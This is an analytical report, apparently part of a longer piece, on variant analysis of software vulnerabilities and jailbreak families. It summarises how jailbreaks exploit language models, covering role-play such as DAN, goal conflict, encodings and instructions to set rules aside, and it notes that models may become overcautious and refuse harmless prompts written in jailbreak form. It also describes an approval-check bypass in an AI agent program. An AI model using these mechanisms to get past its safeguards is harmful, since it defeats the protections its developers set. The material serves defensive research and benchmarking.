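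In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities it had reported through Big Sleep. Most were in open-source software, including the image editor ImageMagick and the media library FFmpeg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Google withheld the details because maintainers hadn't yet fixed the flaws, iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any were variants.

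In 2026, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive Chrome versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Its newer agents can consult all of Chrome's published vulnerabilities and the full history of its code, which would let them use any past bug as a seed. They also run over the same code several times, because a model may find a bug on one pass that it missed on another. One of the flaws they found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could let an attacker who had already taken over part of the browser read local files. Google doesn't say how many of the 1,072 bugs the agents found or how many resembled earlier ones, and outside researchers were also sending far more reports than before.

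Other successful agents start without a seed. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, has a tool that maps the places where outside data enters a program, proposes possible flaws, and has several agents challenge each proposal. In one investigation it found over 100 serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). Consultants reproduce every confirmed finding before it counts. SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla found over 270 flaws in Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. These results suggest that current agents need a seed less than Big Sleep did in 2024, though a seed may still make the search take less work.

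Public records are unlikely to show how much difference seeds make. CVE entries have no standard label even for discovery by AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting an entry, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) points out.

BugStone, a clearer example of variant analysis, uses a language model to turn a single patch into a precise coding rule and identify the functions involved, then searches for code that breaks the rule. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) reports tests of BugStone on 850 known bugs that followed 80 recurring patterns, as well as its use to find new bugs in the Linux kernel. An engineer using CodeQL does something similar but has to write a new query for each pattern.

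Specialised methods don't always improve on a general agent. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared five specialised methods with two general agents and four traditional tools. One specialised method, RepoAudit, mainly used its model to trace paths through the code, then applied fixed rules to those paths, so any mistake in a path carried over into the verdict. The general agents explored projects more flexibly and had better recall, but struggled with complicated files and large amounts of code.

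### INFRASCOPE

INFRASCOPE is an AI system that searches other projects for variants of a known flaw. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (May 2026), Dong, Chen and colleagues designed it for software used to train and run AI models and connect them to other tools. They first surveyed 688 such projects on GitHub and 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 18 projects. Public records showed how an attacker could trigger 232 of the vulnerabilities.

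The survey found similar flaws in projects with similar functions. For example, nine vulnerabilities in five projects involved unsafe loading of model files, and 11 in seven projects let an attacker choose the address from which a server would fetch data. These groups are narrower than ordinary bug classes because they are also defined by what the software was doing. Two flaws in the same group may still have different root causes, so the grouping is only a reason to try searching for variants.

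The llama_index project had more than 17 SQL injection variants in different database modules. In SQL injection, an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Two published examples are the Couchbase and DuckDB modules, which both insert a document's identifier directly into a command that deletes records. The modules use different functions and command formats, so a signature of one might not match the other. An engineer could describe both flaws in a single sentence and then read the remaining modules for the same flaw.

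LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for further training of AI models, have a less obvious pair of flaws. In LLaMA-Factory, a user can give the location of an adapter, a file that modifies a model. The program passes this location through a series of function calls and then loads the file unsafely, which lets a malicious adapter run code on the server. In ms-swift, the web interface puts the location into a text command that starts another program, which loads the adapter unsafely. A query that follows function calls would stop where ms-swift issues the command. INFRASCOPE found the flaw because it searched for the conditions that made the seed work: a user controls the adapter's location, the location reaches the loading operation, and nothing makes the loading safe.

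The system divides the work among three agents. The first summarises the seed's trigger conditions and sorts the target project's files by what they do. The inspection agent starts with files that do the same job as those the seed affects, then moves to code that calls them or that they call. It records the files it has read and the theories it has rejected so that it doesn't repeat work when the model's memory fills up. The verification agent checks each candidate against the code and, where possible, tries a harmless attack in an isolated copy of the software.

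Dong and colleagues gave INFRASCOPE eight known vulnerabilities as seeds and 20 projects to search. It reported 31 candidate vulnerabilities, and the researchers judged 24 to be real. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent that was given each seed's type and path through the code, and with Vulnhalla, which runs CodeQL queries and has a language model filter the results.

| Tool | Candidates reported | Judged real | False alarms | Real flaws missed | Tokens used |
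|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFRASCOPE | 31 | 24 | 7 | 45 | 51.7 million |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384.4 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 16 | 59 | 14.7 million |

INFRASCOPE found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code using less than a seventh of the tokens, and produced far fewer false alarms for people to check. Vulnhalla used the fewest tokens per real flaw but found fewer than half as many. The researchers say they used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, throughout, so the results compare ways of organising a search and are weak evidence about Anthropic's own models.

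The numbers of missed flaws are less certain. They are based on a total of 69 real flaws, which the researchers say they assembled from the tools' reports. But the three tools found at most 59 distinct real flaws between them, so at least ten must have come from somewhere else. The total also excludes any flaws that nobody found, so every tool's true recall could be lower than the paper reports, including the figure of about a third for INFRASCOPE and Claude Code.

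Many of INFRASCOPE's misses occurred because the researchers limited it to three rounds of inspection per project. Within that limit, it never opened some of the vulnerable files in the speech program GPT-SoVITS. With a higher limit, it reported those flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. The false alarms occurred because the verification agent could show that an operation ran, but sometimes failed to detect that the user was entitled to run it. In one case, it flagged a notebook whose purpose is to execute its user's code.

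A variant can match more than one seed. The paper lists how many of the 24 real flaws match each of the eight seeds, and these numbers add up to 32 because some flaws are counted more than once.

In a separate test, the researchers used one flaw in OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, to look for others. OpenClaw could check commands against an approved list, but it treated them as plain text and missed hidden parts that the system would execute. INFRASCOPE found another way around the same approval check, a gap in the checks on who may use a voice channel, and an Android feature that let untrusted web pages send instructions to the app. It found the Android flaw only after a person corrected a mistake in how it had sorted the files. Across both tests, it found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The projects had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE identifiers.

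The other bypass of the approval check is a convincing variant, since OpenClaw again approves one thing and executes another. The voice channel flaw counts as a variant only if the root cause is defined as broadly as a mismatch between what a program checks and what it later allows. The Android flaw looks more like a missing check on who is sending instructions, and an engineer who fixed the original approval code would have had little reason to look there.

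## How often known software bugs turn out to have variants

Nobody knows what proportion of software bugs have variants, because measuring it would require counting variants that haven't been found yet. Published figures instead measure three things that people often confuse. The variant yield is the number of variants found from a seed bug relative to the effort spent. The variant share is the proportion of newly exploited vulnerabilities that are variants of older ones. The broken-fix rate is the proportion of fixes later reported as incomplete or open to bypass.

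These figures can differ widely for the same software. Suppose a vendor fixes 1,000 vulnerabilities in a year, and attackers later exploit 20 new ones, ten of which are each a variant of a different fixed bug. The variant share is 50%, but only 1% of the fixed bugs led to an exploited variant. If researchers report that 30 of the 1,000 fixes were incomplete, the broken-fix rate is 3%. The variant yield is unknown because nobody recorded how many times people searched for variants or how long they spent.

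### Variants found per seed

Reported yields vary widely. Microsoft found four variants of one Edge flaw, while INFRASCOPE found 24 real flaws by searching 20 projects from eight seeds. In *Every CVE Unlocks Another One*, the bug hunter shmulc describes finding two new vulnerabilities in pyLoad, a download manager, after reading about roughly ten old ones.

Averaging these cases would probably overstate how many variants a search typically finds, because people are more likely to publish successful searches. The searches also differ too much in effort to compare fairly, ranging from one engineer's query to tens of millions of tokens. A better estimate would start from randomly chosen bugs, give each the same effort, and include the searches that found nothing.

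### Google's counts of exploited variants

Google's figures give the share of zero-days that were variants of earlier vulnerabilities. Stone took the zero-days that attackers were known to have used and looked for earlier public vulnerabilities that resembled each one. Six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 closely resembled an earlier vulnerability, and Stone published each pair with an explanation of the similarity. By 15 June 2022, Stone had found at least nine variants among the 18 zero-days detected so far that year. Google's full-year review raised the count to 17 of 41.

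| Period | Variants | Zero-days | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 24 | 25% | 12–45% |
| First half of 2022 | at least 9 | 18 | at least 50% | 29–71% |
| All of 2022 | 17 | 41 | 41% | 28–57% |

The intervals treat each group as a random sample from a much larger supply of zero-days. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of zero-days, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

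(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The intervals for 2020 and 2022 overlap between 28% and 45%. If the true share were the same in both years, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The samples are therefore too small to show that variants became more common. Google described the 2022 figure as continuing an unpleasant trend, which is fair if it means that variants remained common.

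The full-year count for 2022 includes the figure for the first half, so the two aren't separate evidence. Assuming that Google kept its earlier verdicts, eight of the remaining 23 zero-days were variants, or 35%.

The zero-days Google counts aren't a random sample either, since they include only those that someone detected. Variants may be easier to detect because defenders already know what the earlier attack looked like, which would inflate the share of variants. On the other hand, an analyst can easily miss a resemblance to an obscure old bug, which is one reason to read Stone's "at least" literally.

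With numbers this small, a few doubtful cases also affect the percentage. Stone doubted that attackers had exploited one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox flaw, because nobody had managed to trigger it without shutting down the process. It stayed in the count because the advisory listed it as exploited. Microsoft listed another Internet Explorer flaw as exploited but withdrew the claim the next day. Leaving out the Firefox flaw gives five of 23, or 22%. Keeping it and counting the Internet Explorer flaw as a variant gives seven of 25, or 28%.

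Later changes to Google's list make a larger difference. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) announced the first review that Google's threat analysts produced jointly with Mandiant. Their total for 2021 was 106, up from Google's earlier count of 69. In *Google*, a news report on the joint review, Paganini (2024) gives a total of 62 for 2022, while Google had checked 41 for variants. If the 62 include all 41, the variant share for that year could be from 27%, if none of the additional 21 were variants, to 61%, if all of them were.

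Google had stopped publishing this share by its review of 2025, in which Charrier and colleagues sort 90 zero-days by product, vendor, attacker and type of flaw but don't count variants. They note that two of the year's zero-days have the same exploitation conditions as a flaw in a Samsung image library. Under Stone's method, that would have been a reason to compare their causes.

### Why some vulnerabilities have several patches

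Qi and colleagues studied fixes instead of attacks. They collected all 25,113 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, as of May 2025, that linked to at least one patch in an open-source project's code history. Of these, 1,646 (about one in 15) linked to more than one patch. Three security researchers read all 1,646 entries and classified the reasons for the extra patches.

The most common reason, in 830 records, was that developers had to repair different branches or projects. A branch is a separately maintained line of a program's code, such as an older version that still receives security updates. In 641 records, the first fix was incomplete. In 119, a fix introduced a new bug. Another category, with 128 records, included documentation or similar changes, while 30 records covered several places in one branch and 16 began with a temporary workaround. Some records belong to more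 than one category.

The 830 records can include several patches for the same known bug, so they are not a count of discovered variants. Suppose the developers of the album program still support versions 1 and 2, and both contain the faulty `read_title`. After fixing version 2, they adapt the same change to version 1. They have now written two patches for one known bug. They didn't need to search for anything, since they knew that version 1 contained the function, and the separate mistakes in `read_author` and `read_caption` remain undiscovered.

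The number of patches therefore depends heavily on how many versions a project supports. ImageMagick, which maintains several versions, needed more than one patch for about one in 3.2 of the vulnerabilities it fixed, compared with one in 17.8 for Linux. This doesn't mean ImageMagick's code has more variants. Copying a fix to a different project is closer to finding a variant, because someone may first have had to discover that the other project shared the flaw. But the study puts branches and projects in one category, so readers can't tell how many of the 830 records involved such a discovery.

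Porting still matters for security because an attacker can use a public fix in one branch to find the same weakness in the others. But in Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed*, Qi said the researchers had measured how long software stayed exposed, not what attackers did, and had found no direct evidence of exploitation between patches.

### Incomplete fixes under one identifier

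The 641 incomplete fixes are about 2.6% of the 25,113 vulnerabilities. One of them, for a Linux file-system flaw from 2012, closely matches the incomplete fix in the album program. The first patch rejected any count above a maximum, but the code could interpret a very large count as a negative number, which passed the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later.

Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which the researchers give a time interval, 336 received their last patch less than a day after the first. In many of these cases, developers probably noticed their own mistakes before anyone outside the project did. In 37 cases the repair took 30 days or longer.

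The 2.6% is probably an undercount, because the method finds an incomplete fix only when the later patch appears under the same CVE number. The two FreeType patches from 2014 and 2020 have separate numbers, so the method wouldn't link them. Qi and colleagues also found no records from after 2020 in which a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, and they point out that the CVE rules had by then put more emphasis on assigning new numbers. Such cases may now have separate entries, which a study like Google's could count but this one could not.

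The researchers also tested whether existing tools could detect when more patches were needed. They gave seven machine-learning models the code from just before the final fix, which was still vulnerable, and the code from just after it. Every model classified fewer than half of the samples correctly, while labelling every sample vulnerable would have been correct for 57% of them. VulBERTa detected only about two of the 738 vulnerable samples. Devign detected 63% of them but also flagged about two-thirds of the repaired code. A security patch often changes only a small part of a function, and the models tended to give the same label to the versions before, between and after the patches.

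Clone detectors did somewhat better. The researchers made a signature from the first patch in each series and searched for it in code that later needed the same repair. FIRE found 52% of the vulnerable samples, compared with the 90% its developers had reported in their own tests. ReDeBug found 17%, down from 38%. Since nearly all the multi-location records involved other branches or projects, these tools missed many copies that the maintainers had already identified. We can learn little from these results about the AI agents that now search for variants, because the researchers excluded large language models, which might have learned the answers from public vulnerability records.

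### Terra Security's count of broken fixes

According to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Terra Security, a company that sells security testing, searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass. Terra researcher Oren Yomtov had noticed such fixes in the company's own work and wanted to know whether the pattern was more general.

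According to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (2026), the share of open-source fixes on GitHub reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026. Yomtov described the rise as about eightfold, which would put the earlier rate at just under 0.3%. The 90-day limit makes the comparison fairer, because people would otherwise have had more time to find problems in older fixes. The wider CVE data also showed a jump that year.

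Bugs that developers usually fix by blocking a list of bad inputs were overrepresented among the broken fixes. One example is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. The server may be able to reach machines on a private network that the attacker cannot reach directly.

Roundcube, a program for reading email in a web browser, had a flaw of this type. The changelog for Debian's version describes the attack as using stylesheet links that point to hosts on the local network (Debian, 2026). According to Vuorikoski (2026), in *CVE-2026-35537+more*, the developers released a fix on 18 March 2026, in versions 1.5.14 and 1.6.14. The fix blocked links to private addresses but missed other ways of writing those addresses and domain names that led to them. The developers closed these gaps under three more CVE entries, in May, July and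 August.

Those four entries would affect each count differently. Someone treating the March flaw as a seed could report a yield of three variants. In Terra's 90-day measure, the March fix counts as broken once, because only the May entry came within 90 days of it. The later flaws add to the variant share only if attackers exploited them before a patch was available.

Terra's method also relies on advisories mentioning the earlier flaw. In February 2026 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that a hacking group was exploiting. The internet company Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft fixed that in April under a new vulnerability number. Help Net Security points out that the new advisory doesn't mention the earlier flaw, so a search for advisories that mention a bypass could miss it. If advisory writers became more willing to mention earlier fixes in 2026, the measured rate would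 rise even if the fixes were no worse.

The share also depends on which advisories are counted. *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that the number of advisories GitHub reviewed fell to a four-year low. A smaller total could raise the share, especially if GitHub dropped minor flaws that few people would re-examine. But the number of fixes would have to fall by seven-eighths for this alone to produce an eightfold rise.

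Terra has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, since Yomtov's advice to keep testing software after patching it would bring work to companies like Terra. This doesn't make the count wrong, but the published percentages are hard to assess without the number of fixes they are based on.

### How attention affects the counts

Terra found that fixes for bugs in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities were about four times as likely to be reported broken as fixes for other bugs from the same vendors. Yomtov thinks the likely cause is that more people examine the patch for an exploited bug, so any gap in it is more likely to be found.

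The broken-fix rate is q × d, where q is the share of fixes that are incomplete and d is the chance that someone finds and reports the gap in an incomplete fix. If attention fully explains why the rate is four times as high for exploited bugs, then d is four times as high for them and q is the same. But vendors often fix exploited bugs in a hurry, which could make more of those fixes incomplete. If q and d were each twice as high, the rate would also be four times as high. Comparing bugs from the same vendors removes some differences between companies, but it can't distinguish these two possibilities.

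Attention could have a very large effect, because people normally re-examine only a small share of fixes. AppSec Labs, a testing firm that rechecks each of its clients' fixes, judged only 42% to be right at first look. Some of the others were mitigated but not yet verified, which isn't the same as a failure. But in 309 cases, about a quarter of the total, the bug was unfixed or only partly fixed. The firm sells this kind of testing, and its clients' software may differ from open-source projects, so its figure shouldn't be used to estimate q for public fixes.

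Even if q were much lower, increased attention could explain the whole rise. If 10% of open-source fixes were incomplete both in 2026 and in the earlier period, the earlier rate of about 0.3% would mean that people reported about 3% of the incomplete fixes within 90 days. The 2026 rate of 2.3% would mean that they reported 23%.

When defenders search harder around a known bug, they find more variants per seed and report more broken fixes, but the variant share of zero-days should fall if they repair those variants before attackers use them. A project with many published variants may therefore have had more careful reviewers than one with none.

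### Whether AI explains the 2026 rise

AI-assisted search may have raised d, since current models can look for what a patch missed. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, February 2026) quotes a description of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looking through past fixes for similar bugs that nobody had addressed. Yomtov believes that attackers are putting a growing share of their effort, and of the AI computing they pay for, into searching just outside the lines that a patch changed.

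Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber that spring, but the timing is only weak evidence that AI contributed to the jump. Only approved partners could use the models at first, and Terra did not directly attribute the jump to AI.

Terra could count only broken fixes that appeared in public advisories, so two of the largest known AI searches could have contributed little to its count. Claude Mythos Preview produced 1,596 verified vulnerability reports for open-source projects over about nine weeks in spring 2026, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). At the time of the analysis, about 95% of them had no public advisory, and only about 6% had a known patch. Unit 42's system NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects, but the company had not published CVE numbers for them, according to Help Net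 Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). If AI caused the jump, it was probably because many other people used models that were already available.

NOVA's results suggest how such searches could affect the broken-fix rate. Only 8% of its findings were of the kinds that fuzzers usually catch. The rest included server-side request forgery and other flaws that don't crash a program, and Terra found that fixes for some of these were especially likely to break. If AI makes such bugs easier to find, more of the recorded fixes will be fragile. However, finding more bugs also leads to more fixes, so the rate will rise only if the number of reported broken fixes grows faster than the total number of fixes.

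AI may also have raised q, because developers now use it to write patches. Researchers at Northwestern University tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). The newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the tests maintainers wrote for the real fixes only about 61% of the time. Some patches failed because they blocked too much, which wouldn't count as an incomplete security fix.

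TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that 1Password's security lab had two AI models write 6,080 patches for six recent vulnerabilities, and 49.3% of the patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Only 26% fully resolved it, though this rose to 65% when the researchers gave the models good guidance. The test covered only six vulnerabilities, and human reviewers would catch some of the bad patches before release. We can't judge how much faulty AI patches contributed to the 2026 rise without knowing how many published fixes AI wrote and how carefully people reviewed them.

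Testing old fixes could help show whether the rise comes from better searching or worse patching. Researchers could randomly sample fixes from 2024 and 2026 and have the same people or agents spend equal effort trying to bypass each one. If they bypassed the older fixes just as often as the newer ones, the rise would more likely be due to better searching or more attention. If they bypassed the newer fixes more often, the patches had probably become worse, though the researchers would also have to compare similar types of bug. They would also need to check any AI agent for prior knowledge of the 2024 bypasses, which might be in its training data.

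## What counts as a family of jailbreaks

An engineer can check whether two software bugs share a root cause by reading the code. Jailbreaks can't be checked this way, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted together, and nobody can identify the few that let a particular jailbreak through. Researchers therefore look for evidence of a shared cause in how the developer trained the model, in the model's internal activity during an attack, or in the text of the attack.

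### Causes in the training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) hypothesised two causes, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can push the model towards a prohibited answer by wording a request so that a refusal would disobey an instruction the model normally follows, or would be an unlikely continuation of the text.

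The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses far less. It may understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, that resembles nothing in its safety training. It then answers as it would any other request.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by changing the part of an attack that was supposed to make it work. One attack gave GPT-4 rules for its reply that left little room for a refusal. When the researchers reversed the rules, the attack failed on every request in their test set. They also used the two ideas to design new attacks, which succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. A reply counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and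 Claude v1.3, are now more than three years old.

The results are good evidence that the two ideas help people find attacks, but weaker evidence that either one works like a root cause in software, because both are very broad. Almost any harmful request sets helpfulness against safety, so "competing objectives" gives a developer about as much guidance as "trusts input" gives an engineer. A narrower description is more useful. For example, a developer who learns that the safety training contained no requests in a certain encoding can add some, then check the other encodings the model can read.

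*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) extended the list with lack of robustness, where safety training includes too few examples of a kind of harmful request, so small changes in wording get past it. In mismatched generalisation, the training includes no such examples. Outsiders rarely know what a developer's safety training contained, so the two are hard for them to tell apart. The taxonomy also needed a separate group for attacks that mix causes. These attacks may be especially hard to stop. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined.

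### Causes inside the model

Jailbreaks that work for the same reason might leave similar traces in a model's internal activity. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such traces in five small open models. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded each model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began its reply. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether the attack would succeed.

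The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two when tested on attack methods included in their training. Guessing would score 50%. But when the researchers trained probes on nine methods and tested them on a tenth, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. They contrast this with earlier work, including that of Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction in a model's activity that corresponds to refusal.

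Both findings could be right. In the win32k case, attackers could reach one faulty callback through the code for menus, tooltips or task switching. Jailbreaks might similarly disturb a model in different ways but all weaken the same refusal signal. If so, a developer who could strengthen that signal would stop several families at once, even though a probe trained on one family fails on another.

The probes may also have failed because they had learned only to recognise which attack method produced a prompt. That could have been enough to score well, since some methods worked far more often than others. On one model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best over 90%. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if that method worked in the same way as a familiar one. The researchers nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests by altering the model's activity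 in directions the probes had identified, so the activity does affect whether a request succeeds. But this doesn't establish a separate cause for each family, and models this small may be a poor guide to much larger ones.

### Groupings based on the attack

Most groupings avoid these problems by classifying the attack instead of the weakness. The simplest group prompts by surface form, such as a shared template or certain phrases. This is easy to automate, but a paraphrase of an attack can end up in a different group from the original. Other groupings use the behaviour unlocked, such as help with violent crime or a breach of privacy, which helps a developer decide which failures matter most. But like the bug class "memory error", they describe the damage, and attacks that unlock the same behaviour may need different repairs.

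MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, groups attacks by mechanism. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide attacks that use a single message into four families:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request and keeps its meaning.
- Encoding Abuse puts the request into another representation or wraps it in a data format.
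- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to set its rules aside or to take on a role.
- Composition and Ordering relies on how the attacker arranges the parts of the message.

The taxonomy divides the families into eight categories, and these into 17 leaves. It assigns each attack to exactly one leaf by its dominant mechanism and excludes attacks that don't have one. This makes counts reproducible and stops a benchmark from filling up with the best-known kinds of attack.

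However, "mechanism" here means what the attacker did to the text. In the album program, this would be like sorting the malformed files without looking for the missing check. Maple and colleagues put visually disguised spelling under Perturbation and encoded text under Encoding Abuse, while Wei and colleagues attribute both to mismatched generalisation. If Wei and colleagues are right, one weakness can produce attacks in two families. Two attacks in the same leaf could also work for different reasons.

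Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks into seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* and let an attack belong to several. They asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%).

| Family | General mechanism | Dialogues | Successful | Success rate |
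|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or a fictional setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds an aim that clashes with refusing | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Hides the request in a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion or pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Prepares the model through the earlier conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
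| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |

The success rates are a poor guide to which mechanisms work best. The students chose their own techniques, the nine tasks differed in difficulty, and one task had a success rate of 48%. With only 13 successes in one family and 11 in another, chance could also explain much of the variation in the rates.

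Many dialogues have more than one label, so adding up the seven families counts some dialogues more than once. The sums are 2,296 dialogues and 311 successes, and treating 311 as the number of working jailbreaks would overstate it by about two-thirds.

### One attack in two families

Suppose a museum has told its chatbot not to reveal the answer to a treasure hunt. A visitor asks the chatbot to act in a story about a guide who keeps no secrets and must answer every question. In the seven-family taxonomy, the story makes this an impersonation attack, and the demand for an answer also makes it a goal-conflict attack. Giarrusso and colleagues classify DAN, a widely shared role-play jailbreak, under both families. DAN succeeded in seven of the 22 dialogues in which students used it.

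The MLCommons taxonomy puts both role play and open instructions to drop the rules under Overt Carriers, so it would place the visitor's attack in one family. Wei and colleagues would probably also attribute the attack to one cause, competing objectives, which is how they explain DAN. The number of families that got past the chatbot therefore depends on the taxonomy.

The museum could learn more by testing the story without the demand and the demand without the story, several times each. If the story works equally well alone, the demand adds nothing and the museum should look at how the chatbot handles fiction. If the attack works only with both parts, classifying it by one dominant mechanism would hide why it succeeded.

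Labels based on reading alone can be hard to reproduce. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 successful jailbreak dialogues, without the final reply, and asked which techniques the dialogues used. On average, it identified 22% of the families that human annotators had recorded, and 26% when given the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants software to sort thousands of jailbreaks into families should first check its labels against human ones.

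### Many wordings or many behaviours

A jailbreak can be broad in two ways, and the difference matters for counting. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a tester can hold the harmful request P fixed and vary the transformation T to measure how many wordings work, or hold T fixed and vary P to measure how many behaviours one wording unlocks.

Suppose the museum's chatbot guards 20 secrets and a tester has 50 wordings of the story attack, which makes 1,000 combinations. In one result, all 50 wordings reveal the treasure-hunt answer and nothing else. In another, a single wording reveals all 20 secrets but fails if changed at all. A count of working combinations gives 50 for the first result and 20 for the second, although the second attacker learns far more. Blocking one exact message could stop the second attacker, at least for a while, but the first would still have 49 wordings that work.

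A universal jailbreak works across many behaviours, and Anthropic's distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks concerns this breadth. Wei and colleagues observe that attackers can often build a jailbreak without reference to the particular request, which makes such breadth possible. This breadth has little to do with variants in code. An attacker who takes over a computer through the album program might read files, delete them or install other software, but these are three uses of one bug, and they show how severe it is.

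Variants in code correspond more closely to breadth across wordings, but a new wording often doesn't count as a variant. In the album program, lengths of 5,000 and 5,001 both cause an overflow, and an engineer wouldn't count them separately because one check stops both. Fifty wordings of the story attack may be just as repetitive. A reworded jailbreak is more plausibly a variant if it still works after the developer blocks the seed, as the later win32k attack did after Microsoft's first patch.

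The closest equivalent to a sibling vulnerability would be a jailbreak in a different encoding that safety training also missed. If training on examples in one encoding teaches the model to refuse in both, the two attacks were closer to two ways of exploiting the same flaw. If the model learns to refuse only in the encoding it was trained on, the developer has to deal with each attack separately.

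### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The malformed album file crashes the unpatched program every time. Some software bugs depend on timing and are less predictable, but jailbreaks are normally unpredictable because developers usually have models pick words partly at random. Wei and colleagues removed most of this randomness in their main tests, then confirmed that their best attacks still worked when it was restored.

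Randomness can make a list of working variants misleading. Suppose a tester tries 100 candidate jailbreaks once each, and each has a 10% chance of working. About ten will succeed. A second round will also produce about ten successes, but on average only one candidate will succeed in both rounds. A tester should therefore try each candidate several times before calling it a variant or a failure.

Success also varies from model to model. In tests by Kirch and colleagues, the best attack method on one model succeeded over 90% of the time, while the best method on another model was a different one and succeeded only 14% of the time. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce published success rates. They attribute this partly to differing definitions of success, and partly to newer models and to attacks designed for one model that don't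 work on others. Software bugs vary between versions too, but an engineer can check whether a version contains the faulty code.

An engineer can also list the places where a variant of a software bug might be. Beer counted 44 handlers on the iPhone's display chip, and someone who reads all of them can tell whether each one checks its sizes. Nobody can list every rewording of a jailbreak, and Maple and colleagues conclude in the taxonomy paper that benchmarks have to sample from the possible attacks. A test therefore measures how often attacks from a particular sample succeed, and results from attacks that all use stories are weak evidence about attacks that use encodings.

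Repairs also differ in scope. The check added to `read_title` affects only albums with oversized titles, whereas retraining changes weights the model uses for every request. In the v1.0 benchmark, Maple and colleagues warn that a developer might train a model to refuse any prompt in the form of a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Across the eight models they tested, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words.

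Refusals triggered by the form of the prompt could explain this odd result, but so could real robustness, errors by the automated judges, or the models' failure to understand the disguised requests. The researchers didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, which would help distinguish these explanations. A developer can change a safety classifier instead of the main model, but a classifier can also block harmless requests.

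### A test for a common cause

Variant analysis is useful for jailbreaks despite these differences. A tester can describe the feature they think made the seed work, then write some attacks that keep this feature and change everything else, and others that remove only this feature. If the attacks that keep it succeed much more often, the description is probably close to correct. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the rules in their attack on GPT-4.

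Repairs can also test whether attacks form a family. The two win32k flaws belonged together because one check in the right place removed both. For jailbreaks, a developer could build a defence from half of a supposed family, then try it on the other half and on attacks from other families. If it stops the unseen members much more often than the outsiders, the family's members probably exploit the same weakness in the model. If it stops both equally well, either the weakness extends beyond the family or the defence blocks too much, so the developer should also try it on harmless requests written in the same style.

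## Whether a defence built from one jailbreak stops its variants

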